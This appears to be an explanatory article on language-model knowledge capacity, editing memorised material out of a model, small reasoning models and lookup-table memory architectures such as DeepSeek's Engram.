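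The training data stated each fact in many different wordings, so the models had to store the facts themselves and not just particular sentences. They stored about 2 bits per weight, whatever their size or depth. Even transformers without MLP layers came close to this, so the capacity isn't confined to one kind of layer. The models needed about 1,000 exposures to each fact during training to reach 2 bits per weight. With 100 exposures, they stored about 1 bit per weight.

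For a model with 8 billion weights, these estimates give the following totals:

| What the model stores | Bits per weight | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Random data | 3.6 | 28.8 billion bits (3.6 gigabytes) |
| Facts seen 1,000 times | 2 | 16 billion bits (2 gigabytes) |
| Facts seen 100 times | 1 | 8 billion bits (1 gigabyte) |

The model's weights take up 16 gigabytes at 16 bits each. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that English Wikipedia and all English textbooks together contain less than 14 billion bits of knowledge, so the model could in principle store all of it.

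The model could not store its training data word for word. If a model has a perplexity of 8 on some text, storing that text exactly takes log₂ 8 = 3 bits per token on top of the model's general knowledge of language. A trillion tokens of such text would need 3 trillion bits, about 100 times the model's capacity even by the highest of these estimates.

### A full disk or an empty one

These estimates measure how much a model can store, not how much of that capacity a real model uses. The models in these experiments had little to do except memorise, while an ordinary language model also has to learn grammar, style, arithmetic and much else.

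Allen-Zhu and Li found that models can store far fewer useful facts than the limit allows. They mixed their biographies with junk text, which made up seven out of every eight training tokens. With 100 exposures to each useful fact, the models stored only a twentieth as much useful knowledge as they did without the junk. In the 8-billion-weight example, that would reduce 8 billion bits to 0.4 billion. Putting a special token at the start of every useful text limited the loss to a factor of two. These results support Karpathy's complaint about internet data, since junk competes with useful material for space. They also mean that a model's size alone isn't enough to work out how many facts it contains.

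The facts that a model demonstrably stores give a lower bound on the capacity it uses for memorised material. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, points out that a model needs enough weights to hold those facts. If an 8-billion-weight model stored 4 billion bits of facts, at 2 bits per weight it would need the full capacity of at least 2 billion weights to hold them. Nobody has measured the total for a real model. Even with that total, the facts might be spread over all of the model's weights, each of which also helps with other tasks. Li divides a model's weights into shares for facts, procedures and language, but does not measure the size of each share.

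Li provides evidence that facts and skills respond differently to better training. Developers have made models of a given size more capable over time. By one estimate, a model with 7 billion weights in 2026 matches one with 70 billion from 2023 on standard tests. Li asked whether knowledge of obscure facts, such as the year a little-known museum opened, has improved in the same way. A model can't work out such facts by reasoning, so it can reliably give them only if it has stored them.

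Across 93 models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion weights, the share of factual questions answered correctly rose steadily with the logarithm of size. Newer models had almost no advantage over older ones of the same size. If factual knowledge per weight had grown as fast as general ability per weight, accuracy should have risen by about 1.3 percentage points a month, but the estimated rise was 0.13 points, which could be due to chance. Small models have therefore been catching up with older large ones in skills but not in obscure facts. This is what one would expect if skills take up less room than facts, but it doesn't show how little room skills need.

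### Finding the rarely used parts

In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025), Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues at Goodfire tried to separate memorised material from everything else in OLMo-2 7B, an open language model with about 7 billion weights. They estimated the curvature of the loss, which is how sharply the loss rises when the weights move slightly in different directions.

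Suppose that moving the weights in direction A raises the loss by 0.01 on each of 1,000 texts. Moving them in direction B raises the loss on one memorised text by 2 and leaves the other 999 unaffected, so the average rise is only 0.002. Direction B is very sharp for the memorised text but looks flat when averaged across the whole collection. Goodfire's *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature* explains that parts of the model shared by many texts therefore have higher average curvature, while memorised passages mostly depend on flat directions.

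To find these directions, the researchers ran the model on about 20 million tokens. For each table of weights they studied in the MLP layers, they recorded the inputs and the gradients at its output, then broke both down into typical patterns. An input pattern's strength reflects how much it occurs, and a gradient pattern's strength reflects how much the loss depends on that kind of output. Each combination of an input pattern and an output pattern is one direction in which the table can change, and the curvature in that direction is roughly the product of the two strengths.

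For example, two input patterns with strengths 4 and 1 and two output patterns with strengths 3 and 1 give four directions, with curvatures of 12, 4, 3 and 1. The researchers kept the most curved directions until these made up 60 per cent of the total curvature, then removed whatever the table contained along the others. In this example, they would keep only the first direction, which provides 12 of the total 20. They edited two tables in each of three of the model's 32 layers.

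The sorting uses no information about which texts the model has memorised, but the researchers used known memorised passages to choose which layers to edit and how much to remove.

### What the model lost

Before the edit, when the model was given 64 tokens of a selected passage from its training data, it reproduced the next 48 without a mistake 99.9 per cent of the time. After the edit, it did so for 3.4 per cent of the passages. Recall of historical quotations, which the researchers had not used to tune the edit, fell from 99.9 to 16.1 per cent. An earlier method that learns to suppress particular passages did about as well on training passages, but the model could still reproduce 60 per cent of the quotations after it was applied.

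The edit affected other abilities to very different degrees:

| Kind of task | Share of the original score that remained |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the relevant text provided | 93–99% |
| Questions answered from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics with a lot of arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

The edit reduced accuracy most on rare facts. Accuracy at naming a company's chief executive fell by 78 per cent, while accuracy at naming a country's largest city hardly changed. The edit also made the model somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text, raising its perplexity from 19.0 to 22.8.

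On mathematics problems, the model often kept its line of reasoning but got the arithmetic wrong. In one word problem, it correctly worked out that three cities had 20, 80 and 160 sheep, then gave the total as 220 instead of 260. Its score on one set of mathematics questions fell from 23.4 to 15.8 per cent, while its score on computer science questions from the same test stayed at about 26 per cent.

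One explanation is that the model had memorised many sums. Merullo and colleagues also consider it possible that flat directions are used for precise calculations that only a few texts need. The hand-written adders show that a general method for addition can fit into very few weights, and such a circuit would look flat on average if most texts contained no sums. Low curvature therefore identifies what the model rarely uses, which includes memorised passages and may include useful algorithms.

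Removing memorised material can improve a network when the material is wrong. Merullo and colleagues trained an image classifier on photographs, 10 per cent of which had random labels. They then edited the network to remove memorised material, which reduced its recall of the random labels from 81.6 to 3.5 per cent and raised its accuracy on new photographs from 67.0 to 71.7 per cent. The same kind of network trained without random labels reached 77.2 per cent, so the edit recovered only part of the lost accuracy.

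### Why deleting memories doesn't shrink the model

The edited language model has as many weights as the original. Removing a direction from a table changes most of the table's numbers without making them zero, as in Astra's edit to Qwen3.5-0.8B.

The edited tables kept their full rank, so an engineer could not replace each one with the product of two smaller tables. Merullo and colleagues also tested a simpler edit that lowers the rank by removing a table's weakest components, without using any text. It suppressed recitation about as well as the first edit in this model, but they applied it to only one layer, and edits of this type sometimes make a model leave out small words or write incoherently.

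The experiment shows that a model can lose much of its memorised text and still reason about as well as before on these tests. Making the model smaller would mean training a smaller network to do the same reasoning, or storing facts separately from the start, as designers do when they add lookup tables. Merullo and colleagues leave to future research whether reasoning models can be trained at smaller sizes.

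### Whether less memory leads to better rules

If a greater capacity to memorise makes a model less likely to learn general rules, smaller models should sometimes generalise better. In *Too Big to Think*, Barron and White (2025) tested this with single-digit addition and subtraction. They left every problem that combines 5 and 7 out of the training data, then checked whether the trained models could solve 5 + 7, 7 + 5, 5 − 7 and 7 − 5. They also trained models to memorise 50 capital cities, first separately and then together with the arithmetic.

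| Approximate size of the arithmetic model | Missing problems solved | Capitals recalled | Missing problems solved after joint training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,460 weights | 100% | 8.2% | 0% |
| 5,260 weights | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 19,940 weights | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 10.6 million weights | 0% | 100% | 0% |

When the models were trained on arithmetic alone, only the smallest solved the problems missing from the training data, which fits Karpathy's view that a poor memory encourages general rules. When the training data also contained facts, no model solved those problems. The smallest model did worst, scoring less than 40 per cent on arithmetic and 2 per cent on capitals. Training a small model on ordinary text poses a similar difficulty, because the text mixes facts with examples of reasoning.

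This is weak evidence about language models. There were only four missing problems, and trying each ten times doesn't make them 40 independent tests. The smallest model hadn't learned addition in general either. On problems with numbers up to 19, excluding those with only single-digit numbers, it got no additions and only 4.75 per cent of subtractions right. Larger networks can also learn general rules, as the clock-arithmetic transformer described earlier did despite having room to store every answer.

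### Why small models miss rare skills

A more serious objection to the cognitive core is that a network may need spare capacity to learn a skill, even if it doesn't need that capacity to perform the skill afterwards. In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) studied networks that have to learn common and rare tasks at the same time.

They began with a simple mathematical model in which every task consists of features, and a network with N neurons can learn N features. It keeps those with the highest

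utility = how often the task appears × how much the feature matters for the task

Suppose a common task makes up 95 per cent of the data and a rare one makes up 5 per cent. In each task, the first feature has an importance of 1, the second ¼, the third ⅑ and so on. Multiplying importance by the task's share of the data gives the common task's first five features utilities of 0.95, 0.24, 0.11, 0.06 and 0.04, and the rare task's best feature a utility of 0.05. A single neuron could represent that rare feature, but in a network with four neurons, training uses all of them for the common task. In a network with five, one neuron goes to the rare task.

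Small networks start to learn rare tasks, but updates for common tasks undo the weight changes from each rare example before the next one arrives. A larger network has already learned the common tasks well, so their updates are small and leave its progress on the rare task intact. Over time, this progress can add up until the larger network learns the rule.

The researchers then tested this with real language models of 4 million to 4 billion weights, trained on up to 210 billion tokens. They added two invented tasks to the ordinary training text, one comparing pairs of tokens according to a hidden order and the other a form of clock arithmetic. Each task had 10,000 possible questions, and they held back half for testing. When the comparison task appeared rarely in the training text, only the larger models learned it well, and they could also answer questions they had never seen. Clock arithmetic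 was harder, and only larger models that saw it often learned the rule.

For the same total number of examples, models did worse when 100 came together every 100 batches than when one came in every batch, which supports the idea that they forget between exposures. In a model with 20 million weights, the weight updates from ordinary text also overlapped with those that affected the comparison task, but in a model with a billion weights there was almost no overlap.

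Huang and colleagues also argue that more training can't always make up for a small size. A standard formula for a language model's loss is

loss = L₀ + A / N^α + B / D^β

where N is the number of weights, D is the amount of data and the other letters are constants. With unlimited data, the last term disappears but the middle one remains. If α is 0.46, as in one well-known estimate, a model a tenth of the size has a middle term about 2.9 times as large. The formula comes from fitting finite experiments, and the researchers acknowledge that it may not hold with unlimited data.

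These results suggest that memory can help a model learn to reason, because the model has to retain examples long enough to find what they have in common. But the results don't rule out a small reasoning model. Huang and colleagues suggest that making a skill more common in the training data may be cheaper than making the model larger. This resembles Karpathy's plan to use large models to select better training data for small ones. In a 2024 post that Willison quoted, Karpathy already expected models to get larger before they could get smaller, because developers would need large models to rewrite the training data.

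### How small a strong reasoner can be

In *Can small AI models think as well as large ones?*, Goedecke doubts that reasoning can be separated from knowledge. People learn ways of reasoning from concrete examples and only later apply them more widely. If a model learns similarly, removing its knowledge of the examples might also remove the reasoning it learned from them.

Goedecke adds that good reasoning may need broad concepts, which may need many weights. Research at Anthropic found that a small model asked about dogs mainly activates a pattern for "dog", while a larger one also has recognisable patterns for "animal" and "pet". A model that can connect dogs with other animals can apply what it has learned about one animal to another. This is a reason to expect some minimum size, but it doesn't show whether that is 1 billion weights or 100 billion.

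Zvi writes in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy* that a person with the same intelligence but far less knowledge would have less wisdom and would in practice be rather dumb. Karpathy partly agrees, telling Patel that a cognitive core would need some basic knowledge, since a model that had to look up everything couldn't think in its head.

Recent small models have done better at reasoning than these doubts might suggest. *Tiny Model, Big Logic* (2025) presents a model with 1.5 billion weights that scored 80.3 per cent on problems from AIME 2024, a difficult American school mathematics competition. Its successor, VibeThinker-3B, has 3 billion weights and scored 94.3 per cent on AIME 2026, according to Raschka's *VibeThinker-3B and the Strength of Post-Training*. The model's documentation, *VibeThinker 3B*, reports that it also solved 123 of 128 problems from recent programming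 contests on the first attempt. On several such tests, it came close to some of the strongest models of the time, which had 671 billion to a trillion weights.

Its developers propose that reasoning with checkable answers can be compressed into few weights, while other abilities depend on size in a different way. For contest problems, Karpathy's guess of a billion weights is within a factor of three of the size of an existing model. Building that model did not require anyone to analyse a model's internal workings, however. It has a standard architecture, and Raschka attributes its strength to additional training of Qwen2.5-Coder-3B.

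VibeThinker-3B also has knowledge as well as reasoning ability. At 2 bits per weight, it has room for 6 billion bits of facts, over 40 per cent of Allen-Zhu and Li's upper estimate for Wikipedia and textbooks together. It may still depend on much of what its predecessor learned from text. Contest problems are also unusual in providing most of the information needed to solve them. A doctor or a historian has to notice which facts are relevant before looking them up, and a high score in a mathematics contest is little evidence that a small model could do that.

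## Language models that keep facts in lookup tables

Engineers can give a new model a separate lookup table for memorised material instead of deleting that material from a trained model. The table can be very large because the model reads only a few rows for each token, so extra rows add almost no arithmetic.

*Large Memory Layers with Product Keys* (2019) describes a transformer with 12 layers and one lookup table that outperformed an ordinary 24-layer transformer and ran twice as fast. Meta used tables with millions of rows in *Memory Layers at Scale* (2024). In both designs, each row has a key, which is a list of numbers. Training adjusts the keys and the rows' contents. The network compares its current activations with the keys and reads the rows whose keys match best.

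Apple's *Pretraining with hierarchical memories* (2025) found that performance kept rising as the table grew. It also suggests that tables suit rare facts because training changes a row only when a text uses it, so common material doesn't keep overwriting the rare facts. Huang and colleagues blamed this kind of overwriting for small models' failure to learn rare skills.

### From a phrase to a row

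In January 2026, researchers at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek and at Peking University published Engram, a simpler design in which a fixed formula chooses the rows. Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026) observe in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* that much of any text consists of names and set phrases. They cite an interpretability study of how a transformer processes "Diana, Princess of Wales". At the last token, the first three layers represent only Wales, the next two represent a royal title, and the sixth represents Diana. They argue that a table could supply the final representation at once, leaving those layers free for other work.

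At each position, Engram takes the last two tokens and the last three tokens as two short phrases. It ignores differences such as capitalization, so "Apple" and "apple" count as the same token. A fixed calculation called a hash function then turns each phrase into a row number, much as in the table Ok and Lee designed.

There are far more possible phrases than rows, so some phrases have to share a row. To limit the confusion this causes, Engram looks up each phrase in eight tables of different sizes. Suppose two phrases have the code numbers 26 and 40, and each phrase's row number is the remainder after dividing its code number by the number of rows. In a table with 7 rows, both phrases lead to row 5. In a table with 11 rows, they lead to rows 4 and 7. The real calculation is more complicated, but it also ensures that two phrases that share a row in one table will rarely share one in all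 eight.

Engram joins the 16 rows into one list and multiplies it by two tables of weights to get a key k and a value v. A gate like the one Qiu and colleagues added to attention heads then controls how much of v enters the network:

gate = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ), where s = (h · k) / √d

Here h is the list of d numbers that the network has computed at the current position. Engram first rescales both h and k to a standard size. The better they match, the closer the gate is to 1. Because h already reflects the earlier text, the gate can shut out a row that doesn't fit, as can happen when two phrases share a row. In the trained model, the gate opened widest at the ends of phrases such as "Alexander the Great" and "By the way".

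Engram is a hand-designed architecture in the same sense as Stockfish's evaluation network. People designed the addresses and the form of the gate, and chose the two layers where the tables feed into the network. Gradient descent set the contents of every row and the weights that control the gate. People did not choose which facts to store, and they cannot read a fact from a row because it is just a list of trained numbers.

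### Equal size, with and without tables

Cheng and colleagues compared Engram with a mixture-of-experts model, the standard design for large language models. Like the Switch Transformer, this model sends each token through only a few of many alternative blocks, called experts. The baseline had 72 such experts in each layer. For the Engram version, the researchers removed 17 of these from each layer and used the 5.7 billion freed weights for lookup tables. Both models had 26.7 billion weights, used 3.8 billion of them for each token, and trained on the same 262 billion tokens in the same order.

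| Test | Experts only | With Engram |
|---|---|---|
| Facts about little-known subjects (PopQA) | 19.2 | 19.4 |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 48.8 | 50.7 |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 28.3 | 30.7 |
| Questions on many subjects (MMLU) | 57.4 | 60.4 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 37.8 | 40.8 |
| Harder science questions (ARC-Challenge) | 70.1 | 73.8 |
| Varied reasoning problems (BBH) | 50.9 | 55.9 |

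With only one model of each kind, a difference of a point or two on one test could be chance. But the Engram model scored higher on all 27 tests, which is hard to explain by chance.

Surprisingly, scores improved least on the two tests of plain recall, although the tables do hold facts. When the researchers switched the tables off in the trained model, it kept only 29 to 44 per cent of its scores on factual questions, but 81 to 93 per cent on questions about a text it was given. This is a harsh test, because the network had never run without its tables. A model trained without tables answered almost as many trivia questions, so most of these facts were probably ones that the experts would otherwise have stored.

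Cheng and colleagues attribute the better reasoning to the layers that the tables free up. The internal numbers at layer 5 of the Engram model were most similar to those at about layer 12 of the baseline, as if the network had become deeper. They also think that attention has more capacity for distant text when it no longer has to assemble phrases. In a test of finding several items in a long text, the baseline got 84.2 per cent right, and an Engram model that predicted ordinary text equally well got 97.0 per cent.

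Both findings fit the explanation, but neither proves it. Similar numbers in two layers don't show that the extra depth caused the higher scores. If the explanation is right, it supports part of Karpathy's argument, since a model reasoned better once it had less memory work to do.

### How much to put in tables

To find the best split between tables and experts, the researchers trained models with 5.7 and 9.9 billion weights, varying how they divided the weights that are idle for any given token. Prediction was best with about 20 to 25 per cent of these weights in tables and the rest in experts. In the larger models, this split lowered the loss from 1.7248 to 1.7109, reducing perplexity by about 1.4 per cent. Models with about 60 per cent in tables did no better than models with none.

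The best split, with a quarter going to the table, shows how much of the job this kind of table can take over, not how much of a model's capacity stores memorised material. That share could be larger, because Engram can only look things up by the last two or three tokens. A question about "the physicist who discovered radium with her husband" doesn't contain Marie Curie's name, so the network has to identify her from the description.

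Engineers can also add tables without removing anything. Cheng and colleagues trained a third model with 18.5 billion weights in tables, which brought the total to 39.5 billion. Its score on the reasoning problems rose further, from 55.9 to 57.5, as did most other scores. Its HumanEval score fell from 40.8 to 38.4. The researchers think the larger tables needed more training.

Other teams have had similar results. *Lngram* (2026) replaced a quarter of a small model's experts with tables, and overall performance improved. *L3* (2026) reports that a different lookup design beat both ordinary and mixture-of-experts models that used the same amount of computation. According to *Scaling Embeddings Outperforms Scaling Experts in Language Models* (2026), phrase tables make up 46 per cent of the 68.5 billion weights in LongCat-Flash-Lite, a model from the food-delivery company Meituan.

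### Cheaper memory

Engram's clearest advantage is that its tables don't have to occupy the graphics processor's own memory, which is fast but scarce. The table addresses depend only on the text, so the program can keep the tables in the computer's ordinary memory and fetch the right rows while the first layer is still running. In a mixture-of-experts model, the choice of experts depends on numbers that have only just been computed, so the program can't determine in advance which ones it will need.

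Cheng and colleagues added a table of 100 billion weights, stored in ordinary memory, to two models with 4 billion and 8 billion weights. The table slowed them by 1.9 and 2.8 per cent respectively. This approach moves a large part of the complete model to cheap storage, but it does not make the complete model smaller, which is what supporters of a cognitive core want.

### Adoption and one failure

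DeepSeek adopted Engram in a commercial model eight months later. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the model's technical report, lists 552 billion weights in the network and 196 billion in tables, so the tables' share is again about a quarter. The developers added phrases of four tokens. They also dropped a short convolution that had followed the gate, because it helped too little to justify the complexity. DeepSeek (2026) released the model on 10 September and four days later began sending it requests meant for the older flagship, V4-Pro. This shows confidence in the model as a whole, but the developers changed so much else that its scores don't show what Engram contributed.

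Alibaba's Qwen team also uses phrase tables with an Engram-style gate. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) gives the same reasons: tables add capacity for almost no computation and can stay in ordinary memory. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next has 125 billion weights plus another 51 billion in a table, according to *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026).

Tables can also fail completely. *Think Twice* (Vollmer, 2026) describes two language models that one researcher built from scratch, with phrase tables modelled on Engram. During training, the gates closed almost entirely, to averages between 0.0001 and 0.0031. Deleting the table of 1.77 billion weights from the larger model changed its loss by less than 0.001, so Vollmer released both models without their tables.

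Vollmer suspects two causes. The first layers of these models already combine neighbouring tokens through short convolutions, which may have made the tables redundant. The tables were also small, with about 1.7 million rows each, compared with 16 million in DeepSeek's model, so many phrases had to share a row. The first cause can't be the full explanation, since most of the layers in Qwen3.8-Flash-Next contain short convolutions too. The gate may be a third cause. Vollmer's formula computes it from the network's current numbers without using the fetched row, so it can't block bad rows while letting good ones through. Vollmer also found that the training program had used the wrong optimiser for the attention layers, and regards all conclusions about the architecture as conditional on that.

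### What the gates reveal about the tables

DeepSeek's tables take up 203 gigabytes, which is a good reason to compress them. In *Let the Gate Decide*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) first confirmed how much the tables hold. Setting them to zero lowered the model's PopQA score from 52.4 to 15.6. Its answers were still well formed but factually wrong.

Storing each number in fewer bits introduces small errors. Engineers who compress tables in recommendation systems usually keep the most frequently read rows precise, because errors there occur most often. Chen and colleagues found that in Engram this rule works worse than choosing rows at random, and the gates explain why. In the question "Who is the author of The Pianoplayers?", the gate is only 0.035 at "The", so an error there hardly reaches the network, but it is between 0.20 and 0.26 at the three tokens of the rare name. The original model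 correctly answered Anthony Burgess, while a heavily compressed version answered Ellen Gilchrist.

The researchers therefore keep a rough copy of the tables on the graphics processors, with about one bit per number, which is precise enough to calculate the gates. The program then fetches more detail from ordinary memory for the rows whose contents matter most, judged mainly by their gates. Reading an average of 1.5 bits per number lowers the PopQA score by about 1 point, and reading 2.1 bits lowers it by about 0.2.

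This raised the model's output per second by 11 to 31 per cent compared with keeping the full tables on the graphics processors. It was no faster than keeping them in ordinary memory, but it needed only 26 to 49 gibibytes of that memory instead of 189. Understanding the network's internals led to a more efficient system here. The network was easier to understand than an ordinary transformer because its designers had built in a gate, a single number that shows how much each row contributes.

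In *Tokenizer-Agnostic Engram Module* (2026), researchers froze tables trained with one model and successfully trained a smaller model to use them. But people can't edit these tables by hand, because each row is a list of trained numbers that several phrases may share.

### Filling the tables by counting

A program can also fill a table without any training. In *A Language Model Architecture Whose Initial Weights an LLM Can Write as Code*, the independent researcher Kim (2026) had the language model Gemini 4 Neon design such a program. It read 31.8 billion tokens of educational web text, counted which tokens tend to follow which, and stored the results in 7.96 gibibytes of tables. The tables make up over 97 per cent of the finished model's bytes. Gradient descent trained only the rest, a transformer with about 103 million weights.

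Suppose "cup of" appears 1,000 times in the text, followed by "tea" 400 times and by "coffee" 300 times. A table can list "tea" with a score based on 0.4 and "coffee" with one based on 0.3. A person can read and check this entry, unlike an Engram row. Kim's model has 18 such sources of suggestions, which Kim calls channels. Five use the last one to five tokens, and others allow gaps, group synonyms together or look for repeated phrases in the current document. Each channel produces a short list of likely next tokens. The lists enter the transformer after its fourth layer and again at the output, and training determines how much weight each channel gets at each position.

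Claude wrote the facts in its science tables from its own knowledge, while Gemini wrote only the method and the contents of its tables came from the text. Counting phrases to predict the next word is much older than neural language models, so the new part is mainly how the transformer combines the counts.

On new text, the model with tables had a perplexity of 46.4, compared with 52.1 for the same transformer without them. On ten other tasks, it scored 1.2 points higher on average, with the largest gains on tasks where common associations help.

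Kim calls the two models parameter-matched because each has about 103 million weights trained by gradient descent. This count excludes the frozen tables. At 16 bits per weight, the transformer would take up about 0.2 gigabytes, and the model with tables would take up roughly 40 times as much. The model with tables also draws on more text, because the program counted 31.8 billion tokens outside the 10 billion used to train both transformers.

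Kim estimates from a standard scaling formula that a transformer about 1.5 times as large would achieve the same perplexity without tables. The extra 50 million weights would take up only about 0.1 gigabytes, so the tables use storage very inefficiently. They make more sense where memory is plentiful and computation is scarce. Kim trained the model on a single graphics processor. Perplexity improved each time the tables doubled in size. Showing that counting is a good way to fill the tables would require comparing them with tables of the same size trained on the same text.

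### Adding facts without training

Kim found that changing a table entry fails to correct such a model. Most of the tables use only the last few tokens, which are nearly always the same just before an answer. Thousands of questions may end in "? Answer:", which doesn't identify the person or place being asked about.

Kim therefore keeps new facts in separate records outside the tables. Each record contains the subject's name, the answer, and the transformer's internal numbers at the point where the answer should begin. A record takes effect only if the name appears in the last 64 tokens and the current internal numbers closely match the stored ones. It then gives each token of the answer, in turn, the highest score.

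Kim added 10,000 facts in this way, at about 12 milliseconds each. The model then answered 99.9 per cent of the questions about them correctly, and 97.4 per cent when the questions were reworded. It gave the same answers as before to 98.2 per cent of unrelated questions, and its perplexity on ordinary text hardly changed. When the model was trained on the new facts instead, it recalled at most 36.3 per cent of them, and its perplexity rose above 1,000.

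This comes from the records, and neither the counted tables nor the program that filled them seems necessary. The same method could probably be added to an ordinary transformer. A more demanding comparison would be with a system that searches the records for the subject's name and puts the matching fact in the model's prompt, as many products built on language models already do. That would also let the model use the fact in its reasoning, whereas Kim's records only supply a fixed answer. For example, if a record lists a scientist's new employer as a university in Oslo, Kim's model can name the university, but the record doesn't help it work out which country the scientist now works in.
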